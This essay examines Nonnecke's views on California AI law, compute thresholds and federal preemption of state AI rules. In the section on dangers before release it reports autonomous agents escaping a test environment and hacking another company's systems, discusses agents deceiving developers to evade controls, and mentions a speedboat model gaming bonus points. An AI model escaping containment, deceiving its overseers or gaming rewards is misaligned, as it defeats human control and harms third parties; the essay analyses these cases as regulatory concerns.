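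Her point about efficiency is more serious, because it doesn't depend on anyone trying to cheat. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year. After two years, a company could match the first models above the threshold with a quarter as many operations, or 2.5 × 10^25. If the original models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, so could the new one, and the law wouldn't cover it. SB 1047 was weaker still, because its cost test would have let models drop out of coverage as computing got cheaper, even if they used just as many operations.

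How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. A high threshold works fairly well for monitoring models that go beyond anything tested before, since the newest models usually need the most computing power. But if some abilities are dangerous whoever has them, a fixed threshold will miss more dangerous models every year.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that the state can change them. On this point, the vetoed bill addressed Nonnecke's objection better than the law that replaced it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the California Legislature's analysis, but legislators would have to pass another bill to act on them.

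The idea of a first filter doesn't fully justify SB 53 either, because a filter should lead to a closer look at what the model can do, and SB 53's second test is based on the company's revenue.

### Dangers before release

Efficiency is a reason to improve the threshold. A harder problem for Nonnecke's approach is that some dangers appear before anyone puts a model to a high-risk use. Barrett recounts that in July 2026, swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked into another company's systems. No bank or hospital had deployed the agents, so a law that listed lending and health care as high-risk uses wouldn't have required anyone to check them first.

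Her own testimony gives a small example of the same problem. The AI speedboat that circled for bonus points went wrong in training, and she warned that such faults could be much more serious elsewhere. Later in the hearing, when Bauer-Kahan asked about deepfake pornography, Nonnecke said that developers of closed models can build in restraints, but third parties can misuse models whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) are public. In that case, the developer's decisions about the model matter at least as much as how it is eventually used.

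Nonnecke could extend her approach by treating a developer's own tests of powerful agents as a high-risk use. That would be sensible, but legislators would then need a measure of capability to define which agents count as powerful. Computing power is one of the few measures available before training begins.

SB 53 partly covers this. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model, and a developer must tell the state whether an incident involved internal use, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so agents that broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone wouldn't meet that test. The incident might still count if the agents deceived their developer to get around its controls and, in doing so, materially increased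 the risk of a catastrophe.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. Until then, there is little official evidence of what problems have been reported under the law in its first year.

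## Why does she think states should regulate AI?

Nonnecke's views on state AI regulation come from a short study, a signed analysis of a White House plan, a post on child safety and a few remarks at a privacy board meeting, but she has never published a full argument for leaving AI to the states. She argues that state AI laws haven't discouraged people from using AI, and that federal agencies shouldn't punish states for passing them. She also wants Congress to pass AI laws, and in July 2025 she spoke well of a federal bill that would leave stronger state laws in force.

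All of this dates from after she joined ARI, when politicians in Washington were arguing over whether states should be able to regulate AI.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A Senate committee proposed withholding broadband subsidies from states that kept regulating AI instead. Both versions exempted laws that promote AI and laws that apply to technology in general.

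According to *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, by Nonnecke's ARI colleague Haykel (2025), preemption would probably override an Illinois law against discriminatory hiring software and might override Texas's data privacy law. A California law on the state's own use of generative AI would probably remain in force.

The ban also covered automated decision systems, which it defined broadly enough to include a statistical score that materially influences a human decision. California would have lost the power to regulate the older, simpler systems that Nonnecke had told legislators not to neglect.

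Supporters later renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and cut it to five years, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

### Her study of laws and chatbots

Nonnecke published her study on 20 June 2025, eleven days before that vote. She took the number of AI laws in effect in each state from the law firm Orrick's tracker and compared it with Google searches for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. She used searches as a stand-in for adoption because state-level user numbers aren't public. Google Trends gives a score of 100 to the state where a term makes up the largest share of searches, and 50 to a state where the share is half as large.

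States with more laws tended to have more searches, and she named California, Colorado and Connecticut as examples. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship, was 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.45 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Squaring these figures shows that the number of laws statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation in searches. A correlation that strong across 50 states would rarely arise by chance. But the three results aren't independent, because she used the same count of laws each time and people who look up one chatbot probably look up the others.

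The study's main weakness is that Nonnecke controlled for no other factors, such as income, education, population or the size of the tech industry. She acknowledged part of the problem by listing better digital infrastructure and busier tech sectors among the possible explanations. Will Rinehart, a critic of state AI laws, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that business use of AI was still highest in tech-heavy sectors. A state with many such businesses may well have more chatbot searches and more legislators who think about AI. Or AI use could lead to regulation, rather than the reverse, if voters who use AI ask for rules on it.

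A correlation across all 50 states can be misleading. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten states with large tech industries each have about ten AI laws and a search score near 80, while the other forty each have about two laws and a score near 50. Laws and search scores would be strongly correlated across the 50 states, even if states with more laws had no higher scores than others in the same group.

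Nonnecke wrote that state laws "may help drive" interest in AI, but she stated without qualification that they do not hinder it. Both claims need the same controls. A law could discourage some Californians from using chatbots, and California would still rank high because so many people there work in technology.

The study also can't detect harm to the companies that build AI, which is what critics of state laws worry about most. Chatbots are largely the same product in every state. If a California rule delayed a new model by six months, Texans would probably wait too, and comparing the two states wouldn't reveal the delay. So Nonnecke went too far in presenting her figures as evidence that regulation doesn't suppress innovation.

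Searches also don't measure what businesses decide. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that differing state laws will make a coffee shop owner "think twice" about using AI to expand across state lines. That owner might search for ChatGPT every day and still decide not to expand.

A better study would track states over time to see whether AI use grew more slowly after a state passed a law than in similar states without one. For now, her figures support only the claim that the public in states with many AI laws hasn't lost interest in AI.

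### Federal money and federal law

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Nonnecke's analysis for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, is mostly favourable. She praised the plan's proposals for research into how models work and for federal testing of whether frontier models could help someone make biological weapons. So she doesn't think AI safety should be left to the states alone.

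Nonnecke objected to the plan's instruction that federal agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related funds, and limit the funds if the state's rules might make the spending less effective. She warned of a "dangerous precedent" in which funding depends on a state's perceived ideology instead of merit or need. She thought this could penalise states with stronger protections for safety, transparency or civil rights.

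As written, the test is narrower than that, since it concerns whether state rules interfere with the funded work. But the plan says little about how to apply the test, which makes her worry more understandable. The day after the plan's release, the chair of the privacy board asked whether it contained any criteria. Nonnecke said that it set no standard and was "very discretionary", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency transcript. An agency that disliked a state's law on biased hiring software could call the law burdensome, and the state would have no agreed definition to cite in response.

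She then brought up a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would give people rights over the use of their personal data to train generative AI. She pointed out that under the bill, states could keep enforcing stronger laws, which she called "quite amenable to what we've been trying to do". Lawyers call this kind of federal law a floor because it sets a minimum that states may exceed, unlike a ceiling, which forbids them to go further.

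Her brief remark about the floor is the closest she has come to taking a position on preemption. She made it as a board member, about one bill on personal data, so we can't tell from it whether she would accept a strong enough federal law as a ceiling.

In 2026 she and a colleague, Allie Maloney, asked Congress for a national law requiring platforms and AI developers to protect minors from foreseeable harm. Juries in California and New Mexico had found Meta liable for harm to minors, and New Mexico had won its case under a state consumer law. In their post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *The recent legal victories against Big Tech are promising*, they argued that court cases take years and that judges could reverse the verdicts on appeal. Nonnecke had made the same case for prevention to the Assembly committee in 2024. The post doesn't discuss preemption.

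### What ARI says

ARI has said far more about preemption than she has, and was fairly open to it at first. Haykel wrote in June 2025 that preemption is "not necessarily harmful" and could spare small companies high compliance costs. But he objected that the moratorium was too broad and offered nothing to replace state laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has since campaigned more bluntly. When Congress considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill in late 2025, ARI publicised a letter opposing the move from state lawmakers in 43 states. The signatories were 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, according to ARI's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.

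Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also fought a preemption bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, with advertisements and petitions in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. ARI called state lawmakers a "backstop" for holding tech companies to account while Congress stalled, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. In *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, it published a warning that companies would use the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act to attack state laws the clause was never meant to cover.

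These are her employer's positions. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists no writing of hers that focuses on preemption, and she has made no known statement on these bills.

### The case for one national law

The best argument for preemption is that California's rules on frontier models would affect people in other states, who had no vote on them. A developer can't train one version of a model for California and another for Ohio, so California's rules on training would in practice apply everywhere, according to a commentary in Lawfare.

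At a House hearing in September 2025, a witness called frontier AI development "a national undertaking" and proposed that each state regulate how AI is used within its borders, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork of indecision’ from state AI laws* (2025).

That division fits fairly well with Nonnecke's 2024 advice to regulate risky uses. Under the witness's rule, California would probably lose SB 53 but could still pass a bill like AB 1018. Nonnecke hasn't endorsed the rule, and the moratorium didn't follow it, since the moratorium would also have blocked state laws on uses.

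The argument about cost also applies to rules on how AI is used. A small firm that sells hiring software in twenty states might have to write different notices and run different tests in each. A coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity (2026) says that large companies may be able to absorb such costs but start-ups can't, and asks Congress for temporary preemption. States can exempt small firms, as AB 2930 would have done, but a firm that outgrows the exemption would still face twenty sets of rules.

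Supporters can also cite precedent. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer notes that Congress overrode state rules on aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. He adds that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to preempt AI laws like his own state's. But planes and medicines have federal safety rules and regulators, which the moratorium would not have created for AI. The light federal rules on internet commerce in the late 1990s, which Thierer also cites, are a closer precedent.

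Nonnecke's favourite model, the EU's AI Act, is a single law for 27 countries. If one set of rules for hiring software works in France and Poland, one could also work in California and Texas, but the US, unlike the EU, hasn't written one.

### The case for the states

Opponents of preemption first point out that Congress hasn't written a national AI law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an op-ed that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes this passage. This is a strong objection to the moratorium, but it would be much weaker if Congress passed a serious law of its own.

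A more lasting argument is that states can try out different rules and let Congress copy what works. The journalist Gideon Lichfield calls this "running 50 experiments at once" in *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*. The approach works well for hiring software, because researchers can compare the results when Illinois requires something that Ohio doesn't. Rules for training AI models are poorly suited to it, because developers will probably follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, leaving nothing to compare.

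State laws may also conflict less than critics suggest. *Patchwork or Consensus*, the Institute for Family Studies' review of AI laws that states passed from 2023 to 2025, found a growing consensus that could serve as a template for Congress.

The California Privacy Protection Agency made a similar case in a letter to the Senate while Nonnecke was on its board. *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) calls worries about a patchwork "overstated" and points out that California passed the first data breach notification law in 2002 and that every state now has one. It also cites federal laws on medical and financial privacy that let states go further. The agency had a stake in the outcome because the moratorium threatened its own rules. Its executive director and several state attorneys general signed the letter, but Nonnecke did not.

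Federal floors don't solve the cost problem, however, because companies would still face different rules in each state that chose to exceed the minimum. Nonnecke seems to favour floors, so she has to argue that the extra protection is worth that cost, which she hasn't yet done.

### Where preemption stands in late 2026

Congress left preemption of state AI laws out of the defence bill, and President Trump signed an executive order against those laws on 11 December 2025. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) mentions SB 53 among the significant laws that California had just enacted. The order provides for lawsuits against states, conditions on federal funding and a government list of "onerous" state laws, but it exempts child safety laws. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) expected the order's targets to include bias testing and impact assessments, both close to what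 Nonnecke had recommended in 2024.

The funding conditions resemble those Nonnecke had criticised in July, but she has made no known statement on the order.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. State laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress overrides them. In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), Gibson Dunn advised companies to expect states to keep passing and enforcing them.

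Colorado still gave way when its AI Act was challenged in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement that same day and that the court blocked enforcement three days later. Legislators then passed a narrower replacement. Because the state had already agreed to pause enforcement, the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a state that contested the suit.

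Federal bills that aren't mainly about AI could also affect California's AI rules. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* reported that new federal privacy bills could override the California Consumer Privacy Act. The rules on automated decisions that Nonnecke voted for depend on that act, so overriding it could end them too.

In August, the Fortune commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) warned that the dispute over preemption could prevent the passage of a federal AI law that the country needs anyway. By early December, Congress had not passed a general AI law, and SB 53 remained in force.
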